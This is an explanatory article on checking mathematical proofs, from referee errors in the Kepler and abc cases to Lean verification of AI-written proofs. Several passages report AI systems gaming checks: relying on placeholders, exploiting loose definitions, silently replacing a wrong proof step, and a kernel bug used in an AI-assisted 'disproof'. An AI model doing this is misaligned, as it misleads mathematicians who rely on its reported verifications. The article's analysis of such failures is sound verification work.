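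Wiles took more than a year to repair the proof, with help from his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994 he saw that an approach he had abandoned years earlier would fill the gap. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, says that the published proof runs to about 129 pages and took months of painstaking work to verify; Anthropic's Claude has since produced a version that a computer has checked in full. The referees found the error in 1993 because they worked under unusual conditions. Six experts shared one manuscript, they knew that the whole profession was waiting, and Wiles answered their questions.

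Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. Their classification lists every one of them, and about a hundred mathematicians proved it in hundreds of articles. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. But one case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on a typescript of about 800 pages by Geoffrey Mason, which he never published and which turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled the case in 2004, in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages.

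Referees had checked the articles on the classification of finite simple groups one by one, but nobody had the job of confirming that together they covered every case. For about twenty years, mathematicians used the classification to prove other theorems. The list of groups turned out to be correct, but they had no proof of it until 2004.

### Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998 that they had proved the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, about 74%. Their proof reduces the problem to one ball and its near neighbors. A computer lists every pattern of neighbors that a denser packing might contain and rules out each one. The text was about 250 pages long. Hales's programs had more than 50,000 lines and Ferguson's separate programs had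 137,000, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009).

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees for Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, who did much of the work in a three-year seminar in Budapest. They could not inspect all the code, so they tested particular assertions, checked that the parts were consistent, and tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind each step. Everything they tested was essentially correct. In 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the referees "became exhausted and quit". The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after he submitted it.

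The 99% was the referees' judgment, and sampling alone could not have justified it. If they had tested 300 randomly chosen assertions and found all of them correct, they could have been 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the assertions in the proof were wrong. If the proof contained 5,000 assertions, there could still be about fifty errors, any one of which might be fatal. The referees had better grounds than this, because they understood the strategy and could see which assertions mattered most. But tests of this kind can show that errors are rare without ruling them out.

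In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to avoid the need for referees by formalization, which means rewriting a proof in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. A large international group finished the project in 2014, after about twenty person-years of work, with a formal proof about half a million lines long.

While preparing the text for the formal proof, Hales and his colleagues found a gap that the referees had missed. The main estimate, the most difficult part of the original proof, assumed without complete justification that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons. Filling the gap took about thirteen pages. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) describe this as the most significant error they found and say they also corrected hundreds of small ones. The referees had been right about the theorem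 and the general approach, but the proof they were 99% sure of was incomplete.

Hales and his collaborators verified a rewritten proof rather than the 1998 one. The new proof divides up space differently and uses a new set of inequalities, and they say plainly that they cannot vouch for the original. They checked the list of neighbor patterns in one proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and then translated the resulting statement by hand into the proof assistant they used for the main proof. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

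### How often published proofs are wrong

These cases are famous because the theorems were important, so they give little idea of how common errors are. In his 2014 lecture, Voevodsky described several errors from his own part of mathematics besides the one in his theorem with Kapranov. Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the first lemma of an influential 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch, and the repair replaced one paragraph with thirty pages. Mark Spivakovsky announced a proof of another major conjecture, and people believed the proof for several years before someone found a mistake in it. But Voevodsky did not say how many papers in the field had held up, so his examples cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

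Flyspeck led to hundreds of corrections in a text of about 300 pages, on the order of one per page. Some of the errors may not have been in the older text, and almost all were harmless. If ordinary papers are similar, a referee who finds a few small mistakes has learned little about whether the theorem is true.

AI systems have made it easier to look for serious errors in published proofs. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of mathematics. The AI reported a mistake in five, and he confirmed that all five were real. Some were theorems that had counterexamples as stated. If "a few dozen" means between 24 and 60, the AI found errors in between 8% and 21% of the papers.

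The sample is small and he did not choose it at random. It included a 2023 paper of his own with a calculation he had long doubted, and his co-author had already found the same mistake in it. But he does not know how many errors the AI missed, so the true proportion may be higher. The theorem in the 2023 paper still seems to hold. His results suggest that mistakes in refereed papers are fairly common, but they don't show how many published theorems are false.

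### Rereading and reproving

Studying a paper in a group does not always expose its errors. From 1993, several groups studied one of Voevodsky's papers in seminars and used its results in their own work without noticing anything wrong. Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was false and could not be saved only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the same material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application, and published the correction in 2006. The groups probably missed the error because most people attend a seminar to learn a method they can use, whereas Deligne was checking the argument, with its author in the room to answer him.

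In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem using Kempe's swaps and his general plan. Their proof replaced his few simple cases with 1,936 configurations and took about 1,200 hours of computer time. Critics objected that nobody could read the computer's part. Rutherford reports the reply that the hand-checked parts had contained more errors than the machine-checked parts, although all the errors could be fixed. In 1997 another team reduced the number of configurations to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof.

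Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a second-generation proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which rebuilds the argument in one series of volumes instead of relying on hundreds of separate articles. Mathematicians writing such a proof know the final list and where the difficulties lie, so they can choose a more direct route. But the work is slow and can introduce new mistakes. When Hales began rewriting his proof in more detail, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. It became manageable only after 2007, when Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide up space.

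For ordinary papers, Castillo-Ramirez proposes a less laborious check, in which journals run an AI on each submission and ask the referees to look into any specific objection it raises. Certifying every proof in a paper might take him weeks, but he can confirm in minutes that a lemma fails for n = 2 if someone shows him why. He would also like every published paper to have a public record of reported mistakes, showing which ones people have confirmed and which the authors have fixed. Journals rarely publish corrections, and many errors are known only to experts who have never written them down.

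## The dispute over Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of Kyoto University's Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences, announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a central problem in number theory. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix identified in writing the step they thought failed, but Mochizuki replied that they had refuted a different argument. A journal published the proof in 2021, and mathematicians were still arguing about that step in 2026.

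### The conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns sums a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor. The radical of abc is the product of the primes that divide a, b or c, with each prime used once. For 14 + 15 = 29, the primes are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 29, so the radical is 6,090, which is much larger than c. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are only 2, 3 and 5, because 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, so the radical is 30, which is smaller than c.

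Sums of the kind 3 + 125 = 128 are rare, but there are infinitely many of them. The conjecture is that they run out if c has to beat the radical by a little more. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, states it as follows. Write r for the radical. For every number ε greater than zero, only finitely many sums satisfy

c > r^(1+ε).

The sum 3 + 125 = 128 is one of the exceptions if ε is 0.4, because 30^1.4 is about 117, but not if ε is 0.5, because 30^1.5 is about 164.

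Number theorists care about the conjecture because so much follows from it. Suppose, as many of them expect, that c is always less than r². If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, then cⁿ is less than the square of the radical. The radical is at most a × b × c, which is less than c³, so cⁿ is less than c⁶ and n is less than 6. This short argument proves Fermat's Last Theorem for all exponents of 6 or more.

Simpson could test Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem on a sphere and see that it was false. Mochizuki's critics have no such outside check because most of them think the abc conjecture is true, so they can only look for a mistake in the proof itself.

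### Four papers in a new vocabulary

Mochizuki posted his proof in August 2012 in four papers totaling about 500 pages. The published versions fill more than 700. The proof uses what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, whose objects have names such as "Hodge theaters" and "log-shells". The theory depends on papers he had been writing since the 1990s.

Mochizuki's colleagues wrote surveys and ran seminars, and from 2015 mathematicians held workshops on the theory in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford. Project LANA (2026), a group that has since examined the proof, recalls that many outside experts still could not identify its key points or tell what they would have to check. According to Peter Woit's *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, Ivan Fesenko, a supporter of Mochizuki, argued that people should ignore skeptics who had not studied the theory continuously for two years.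 Few number theorists would give up two years of research to find out what was wrong with a proof they already doubted.

### How the proof is meant to work

Mochizuki turns the conjecture into a question about elliptic curves, which are cubic equations of a certain type. Each curve has a height, a number that measures how complicated it is, and the conjecture follows if the heights are small enough. He tries to limit a height h by showing that multiplying it by some whole number N hardly changes it:

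N × h ≤ h + C,

where C is comparatively small. Subtracting h from both sides gives h ≤ C / (N − 1). If N is 10 and C is 90, then h is at most 10.

To get this inequality, he takes two copies of a number system and links them so that x in one copy corresponds to x to the power N in the other. In a simplified version where N is 2, the number 3 corresponds to 9 and 5 corresponds to 25. The link preserves multiplication but not addition. The product 3 × 5 = 15 corresponds to 225, which is 9 × 25, but the sum 3 + 5 = 8 corresponds to 64, while 9 + 25 is 34.

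Any fact that depends only on multiplication, such as whether one number divides another, holds in both copies or in neither. Mochizuki says that an algorithm can use what the copies share to reconstruct enough of the rest to calculate the height with limited error. Theorem 3.11 of his third paper describes the algorithm, and Corollary 3.12 states the inequality. The dispute is about whether the corollary follows from the theorem.

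### The visit to Kyoto

In March 2018 Scholze and Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix then published a report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, in which they simplified the theory by treating identical copies of an object as one object, as mathematicians routinely do, and checked whether the measurements of height still agreed.

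Scholze and Stix found two routes from the same starting point to the same number line. One route leaves a height unchanged. The other multiplies it by the average of the squares 1², 2², 3² and so on, up to a limit that depends on a prime number chosen at the start. If the prime is 11, the squares are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, which average 11, so the second route turns a height of 1 into 11.

Mochizuki could make the two answers agree by allowing an error at least as large as that factor, but the inequality would then be useless. In the simplified terms above, N × h ≤ h + C would become N × h ≤ N × h + C, which is true however large h is. Scholze and Stix concluded that small changes would not rescue the proof.

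### Which argument did they refute?

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had merged objects that his theory has to keep apart. If someone drops the labels from the two linked copies in the example above, 3 and 9 become the same number, and contradictions naturally follow. Project LANA points out that Mochizuki agrees with Scholze and Stix that the two routes conflict when everything happens inside one number system. Both sides therefore accept the calculation, but they disagree about whether it belongs to Mochizuki's theory or to a cruder one.

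James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, came to side with the critics. In a comment on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), he compares using the labels to typing the left side of a faulty equation into one computer and the right side into another, so that neither shows an error. But a commenter at nForum (2018), who said he could not judge the proof, distrusted the simplification because identifying objects can destroy information.

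Both concerns are reasonable, so no general rule about simplifying can settle the matter. A critic who refutes a simplified argument must also show that the original fails whenever the simplified version does. Mochizuki complains in his *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) that Scholze and Stix never did this and merely said they were confident that restoring the details would make no difference. His complaint is fair, but a defender who says the missing details matter should be able to show how they produce the inequality.

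Mochizuki and his critics Scholze and Stix have not discussed the proof directly for years. In June 2022, Mochizuki sent Stix an email titled *Invitation to reopen dialogue concerning IUT* and asked for an answer within about three months. He says that Scholze and Stix have refused many such offers. His own writing has probably not helped. Woit's *ABC is Still a Conjecture* describes a 65-page response in which Mochizuki never names the two men and calls his critics the "redundant copies school".

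### Joshi's repair

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, thinks Mochizuki and his critics are both wrong. In *The status of the Scholze-Stix Report* (2024), he says that mathematicians accepted the critics' conclusion because neither Mochizuki nor his supporters could give satisfactory answers or examples. Joshi thinks mathematicians should not have rejected the proof without fully understanding its ideas.

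Mochizuki's proof needs many of what he calls "arithmetic holomorphic structures", which are roughly the different settings in which the theory does its arithmetic. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that Mochizuki never proved that many exist, and that Scholze and Stix noticed this but wrongly concluded that many could not exist. Joshi says that he has defined the structures precisely, constructed many examples and completed the proof.

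Neither side accepts this. Mochizuki compares Joshi's papers to ChatGPT's hallucinations and says that Joshi has published nothing in the relevant fields, an objection that does not identify a flaw. Scholze also disagrees with Joshi, and the experts Woit asked were pessimistic. Woit hopes that Joshi will submit the work to a good journal whose referees will either vouch for it or show him where it fails. He sees little point in outsiders debating it until another expert can explain why it works.

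### The burden of proof after publication

In 2020 the journal *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* accepted Mochizuki's four papers, more than seven years after he submitted them. He was the journal's chief editor and his institute runs it, although other editors handled the papers.

When a journal accepts a proof, mathematicians usually rely on the theorem until someone finds an error, so Mochizuki thinks his critics have the burden of proof. He points out that Scholze and Stix never published their report in a refereed journal. He also cites a European Mathematical Society rule that mathematicians should announce theorems only if they can soon provide full details, and he thinks critics should meet the same standard. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami also put the burden on critics by offering $1 million for a refereed paper that showed an essential defect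 in the theory.

O'Neil had taken the opposite view three months after Mochizuki posted his papers. She wrote that someone who claims a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and that it would be kind of them to try to understand it but they are not obliged to.

Who has the burden of proof should depend on what the critics claim. In 2020 Scholze wrote that nothing like Mochizuki's method could work. That is a strong mathematical claim, so he should prove it. But someone who says only that the papers do not justify Corollary 3.12 can point to the step and ask for the reasoning, as Nick Katz did when he refereed Wiles's proof. Katz did not have to show that the upper bound Wiles needed was false. Publication does not change this, because a referee's approval does not give readers the missing reasoning.

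### Mochizuki turns to Lean

Writing the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, would force someone to spell out that reasoning. In a comment on Woit's 2025 post, the mathematician Timothy Chow said that a Lean proof of the abc conjecture would settle the main controversy at once. If an AI had written the code, people would first have to run the tests that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends.

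Chow also explained that a failure to produce a Lean proof would not refute Mochizuki, because Mochizuki could always blame the people writing the code, and no program can show that a person who claims to have a proof is bluffing. But Chow thought that if someone spent millions of dollars on the attempt and still got no proof, even non-mathematicians would eventually see that Mochizuki did not have one. Chow saw no sign that Mochizuki's side wanted to formalize the theory, but Mochizuki called formalization an important goal in his October 2025 report.

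In April, Mochizuki (2026) set out a plan in *On the Formalization of IUT* to formalize the disputed step first, then Theorem 3.11, the first two papers, the earlier work they rely on, and finally the numerical estimates. His group was still early in the first stage and had written what he called "skeletal" code for the last part of the disputed step, starting from a "Theorem 3.11.5" that does not appear in the published papers.

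Mochizuki regards the logic of the disputed step as simple. He wants to use Lean mainly to communicate it, by giving other mathematicians a record they cannot misread. He was not ready to release the code, but Project LANA saw an early version and found that it still had many unexplained parts. Skeleton code like this can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but running it does not test the disputed claim if that claim is one of them.

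### What Project LANA found

Fumiharu Kato of ZEN University in Japan began preparing Project LANA in 2023 to examine the theory independently. Its core members include the Lean experts Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya, and Hoshi, who also works on Mochizuki's formalization. Kawakami helped fund the project.

After a year of intensive meetings, the group narrowed the problem to one claim in February 2026. Mochizuki calculates the height of the same object in two ways, directly and through his algorithm, and calls the calculations "tautologically equivalent", meaning that they obviously amount to the same thing. The group needs a proof that the direct calculation matches one of the algorithm's possible results, but has not found one.

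Part of the dispute is over what Mochizuki means when he says that the algorithm's output is "linked" to its input. The group notes that if he means only that the two objects can be matched in some way, the claim is true of any two objects of that type and so is uninformative. Similarly, anyone can pair off the cards in two shuffled decks without putting each card with its duplicate.

Project LANA agrees with Scholze and Stix that the two routes they describe conflict, and that forcing the routes to agree would ruin the inequality. But it does not think Mochizuki's argument has to use those routes, because he compares two calculations on one side of the link rather than heights on opposite sides. It describes the claim he needs as "not manifestly false" and takes no position on how hard the problem would be to fix. Many members think the original paper contains no proof that anyone could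 formalize, but the members did not all agree.

Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concluded that the group had found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix had said there was a problem, and that the journal's refereeing had failed. A reader, Wolfgang Keller, objected that the group rejects Scholze and Stix's explanation of the problem. Keller is right that it does, but the journal's readers still lack a proof of the disputed step, whichever explanation is correct.

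On July 17, 2026, ZEN University said in *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* that the group was still suspending judgment. The proof might have a real gap, or the members might not understand it well enough. A lack of understanding is hard to rule out, but the group could not write the step down even with Mochizuki's answers to its questions and help from Hoshi, who has worked on the theory for more than a decade.

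The work involved is now a weaker excuse for leaving a proof unformalized. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. However, mathematicians had been explaining that proof to one another for three decades, while nobody has yet explained Mochizuki's disputed step in a way that Project LANA can follow.

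The abc conjecture apparently remained open in early December 2026, although *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems that people had recently solved with AI, including the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. If an AI proves the conjecture by another method, mathematicians will know it is true but will still not know whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.

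## Checking proofs by computer

Mathematicians still disagree about Mochizuki's disputed step partly because nobody has written it out in full. Anyone who uses a proof assistant such as Lean has to write out every step, which the program then checks. Readers then have to decide whether they trust the program and whether the theorem it checked is the one they care about, rather than whether each part of a long argument is right.

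### What the kernel does

In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Applying such a function f to a proof p of A gives f(p), which is a proof of B. The kernel, the small core of Lean that decides what counts as proved, checks that f takes proofs of A and that p is one. A long proof can need millions of checks like this.

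The kernel checks every step, unlike a referee who spot-checks a long proof. The kernel misses an error only if it has a bug. Readers don't need to know who wrote the proof, because the kernel rejects a wrong step whether it came from a careless mathematician or an AI trying to cheat.

Most Lean proofs build on a shared library called Mathlib. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions from over 700 contributors, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Contributors can rely on one another's theorems without rereading the proofs. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes mathematicians splitting a problem into small pieces, solving them separately and combining the results with confidence.

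Formalizing a major theorem used to take years, as Flyspeck did, but AI systems can now do nearly all of the writing. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. formalized a proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, in about 500,000 lines that it later cut to 200,000. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September, and Axiom has since announced one for the classification of finite simple groups. A formal proof could not have a gap like the missing quasithin case, because the kernel rejects a proof by cases if any case is missing.

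### A false statement that looks right

Lean cannot tell whether a statement means what its author intended. These two lines look like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
def FermatLast : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem can be misstated in the proof assistant Lean as the claim that for all x, y, z and n in ℕ, the natural numbers, if n is greater than 2 then xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because ℕ in Lean includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring x and y to be greater than 0 would fix it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an almost identical example on his blog, Xena.

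Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of something called FermatLast. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that Lean's notation is flexible enough for someone to redefine the natural numbers and then "prove" a statement that only looks like Fermat's.

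### Buzzard's four questions

On November 12, 2026, Buzzard published four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a theorem, especially if an AI wrote the code.

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Eight days later Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero when s is −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. Within about a day, the Lean and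 Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and passed all four of Buzzard's tests.

The statement was easy to check because Mathlib already contained it, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before Alpöge's proof existed. It fits on one line and describes the exceptional zeros as −2(n + 1), where n starts at 0. Other mathematical claims are harder to state. Buzzard reports that a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked its definitions of the "sporadic" groups, which belong to no general family.

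Buzzard thinks the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If a definition had described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no one could prove it. But the proof doesn't rule out a faulty definition that let extra groups onto the list, because the theorem would still be true, just less informative.

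Compiling a very large proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported compiling the code and reproducing the same raw proof file, which a fault on one person's computer could not explain.

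Code can also compile without proving what it appears to prove. Its author may have used "sorry", a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result, or added the hard part as a new axiom. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs from one AI model because they relied on such a placeholder. To test Alpöge's proof, Lean users wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement without a proof. Two programs then confirmed that his code proves exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the code assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

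According to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), critics called some of the proof's intermediate definitions vacuous, meaning that they imposed no real condition. Such definitions can confuse a reader, but they cannot make the final theorem wrong, because its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernel checked every step leading to it.

For the last question, the people checking the proof exported it to a file that contains no runnable code, so that nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere with the test. Lean's manual advises treating any unreviewed AI-written proof as possibly malicious. The exported file is about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently of Lean's official kernel, accepted the proof after 28 minutes, and a newer checker called con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes. The older version of con-leche that came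 with Lean had given no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he repeated most of this at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. None of the checks required anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein and Sutherland both published what anyone needs to rerun their checks, which matters because they both used Anthropic's Claude Code, which might seem too close to the proof's origin.

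### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Six weeks before the Riemann proof, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an AI model, with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45% came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code and says that in about 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem.

OpenAI had never said that it did, and Buzzard suspects that the company released the papers before it had finished formalizing them. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw the Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the whole result. In mid-November, nobody had yet gone through the four questions for many of the other papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect those papers to fail.

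OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company also revised 14 others (Grossman, *Mathslopapocalypse*, 2026). None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have caught a wrong sign, but the withdrawals are weak evidence that the formalized papers are better, because all three came from a single mistake and more than half of all the manuscripts had no code.

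### When the formal statement is not what people meant

Mathematicians argued about what theorems mean long before they had computers. Around 1750 Leonhard Euler stated that solids with flat faces satisfy V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) point out in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mathematicians took another century to work out which solids the formula covers. Anyone who formalizes the theorem in Lean has to choose a definition of "solid", and Lean cannot check whether that definition is the one Euler had in mind.

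Google DeepMind's Formal Papers flags papers when a formal version of a key claim turns out to be false. Its makers say that a flag alone does not show that the paper is wrong. Authors often leave out conditions that their readers take for granted, such as the condition that the numbers in Fermat's Last Theorem are positive. If the formal version also leaves them out, a computer can disprove it without disproving what the authors meant. Someone who knows the subject has to compare the formal version with the original claim to find out whether the paper has a real error.

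AI systems also exploit loose definitions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof. For a 2025 benchmark, researchers had AI models translate problems into Lean, then used automated filters to compare each translation's meaning with the original. The filters rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and human experts found more errors among the rest.

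*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how formalization can both expose a mistake and hide one. At the author's request, GPT-5.6 Sol worked day and night for eight days to formalize this algebra paper. On the second day it found and repaired gaps in two of the arguments, which several AI reviews had missed. But a comparison of the finished formalization with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on extra assumptions that did not follow from the paper's own. The kernel accepted the proofs because a theorem with extra assumptions can still be valid, even though it is not the theorem in the paper.

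### The prose proof beside the code

Even when the statements match, the proofs may not. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true theorem. The theorem says that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

In the wrong proof, the left side is factored as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are said to be nonnegative. At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles, the chatbot used the correct factorization without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, but anyone who took that as a check of the original argument would have been mistaken.

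This happens because the AI's task is to produce a proof that Lean will accept. If a step in the prose is wrong, the AI has to replace it to succeed, and if the step is right but awkward, the AI may replace it anyway. So the formal proof supports the prose proof's conclusion but not its steps.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a prose proof and a formal one in Lean. One estimate in the prose proof bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the Lean version uses five, which makes it weaker. Another estimate differs in both its statement and the proof OpenAI's model gave.

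Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not say that the prose is wrong. The differences between the prose and the code do not matter to someone who only wants to know whether fluids can behave in this way. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative estimate in another proof is relying on a claim that the Lean code Bastounis and colleagues examined does not prove.

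They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst possible cases, so we cannot infer from it how often an AI will mistranslate an ordinary paper. A journal could ask authors to link each lemma to its Lean counterpart and ask referees to compare the two, which would be far less work than checking the lemmas themselves.

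### Bugs in the kernel

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with help from AI. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

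de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Leonardo de Moura created Lean. When one definition used another in a particular way, the kernel built a simplified helper definition. If the inner definition had a parameter that it never used, the parameter dropped out of the helper and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's proof hid a badly formed expression there.

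Kiran Gopinathan exposed the problem without needing to know anything about Collatz. He used the same trick as the Collatz proof to make Lean prove False, its standard false statement, from which every other statement follows. This is the strongest form of the proves-too-much test, and it made the Collatz proof indefensible. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

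Nanoda had missed the same flaw because of an unrelated bug, which its maintainers had fixed a week earlier. If two checkers each let through one bad proof in a thousand, and their failures are independent, only one in a million gets past both. That figure does not apply to a planted flaw, because whoever plants it can look for an expression that both programs mishandle. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

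Lawrence Paulson, who developed Isabelle, a rival proof assistant that has had bugs of its own, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura gave some evidence to the contrary. OpenAI had used an AI to search for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught every bug the AI found. Those bugs came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that anyone was relying on, so both men may be right.

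A verified checker comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, supervised Claude as it wrote one, con-leche, and proved it correct. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from ordinary set theory. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that this rules out programming mistakes in the checker but not in the compiler that turns it into machine instructions. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into con-ron, a version in the programming language Rust, which uses a different compiler.

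The argument for con-leche is partly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let through a bad proof. But for a false theorem to get through as well, con-leche would also need a flaw of its own that affected that particular theorem. The remaining assumption is that set theory is consistent. Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, describe the version that matches Lean's logic, which is standard set theory plus axioms about very large infinite sets. Some mathematicians may doubt those axioms, but nobody has found a contradiction in them.

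In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The loose definitions and placeholders in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* suggest that agents have easier ways to cheat. A reader with an hour to check a new AI-written proof should probably spend most of it on the statement and the assumptions.

### Proof as a social process

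In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an attack on using formal methods to prove software correct. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because people read the proof, criticize it, simplify it and use it in their own work. Nobody does this with a long formal proof, so in their view people cannot trust it in the same way.

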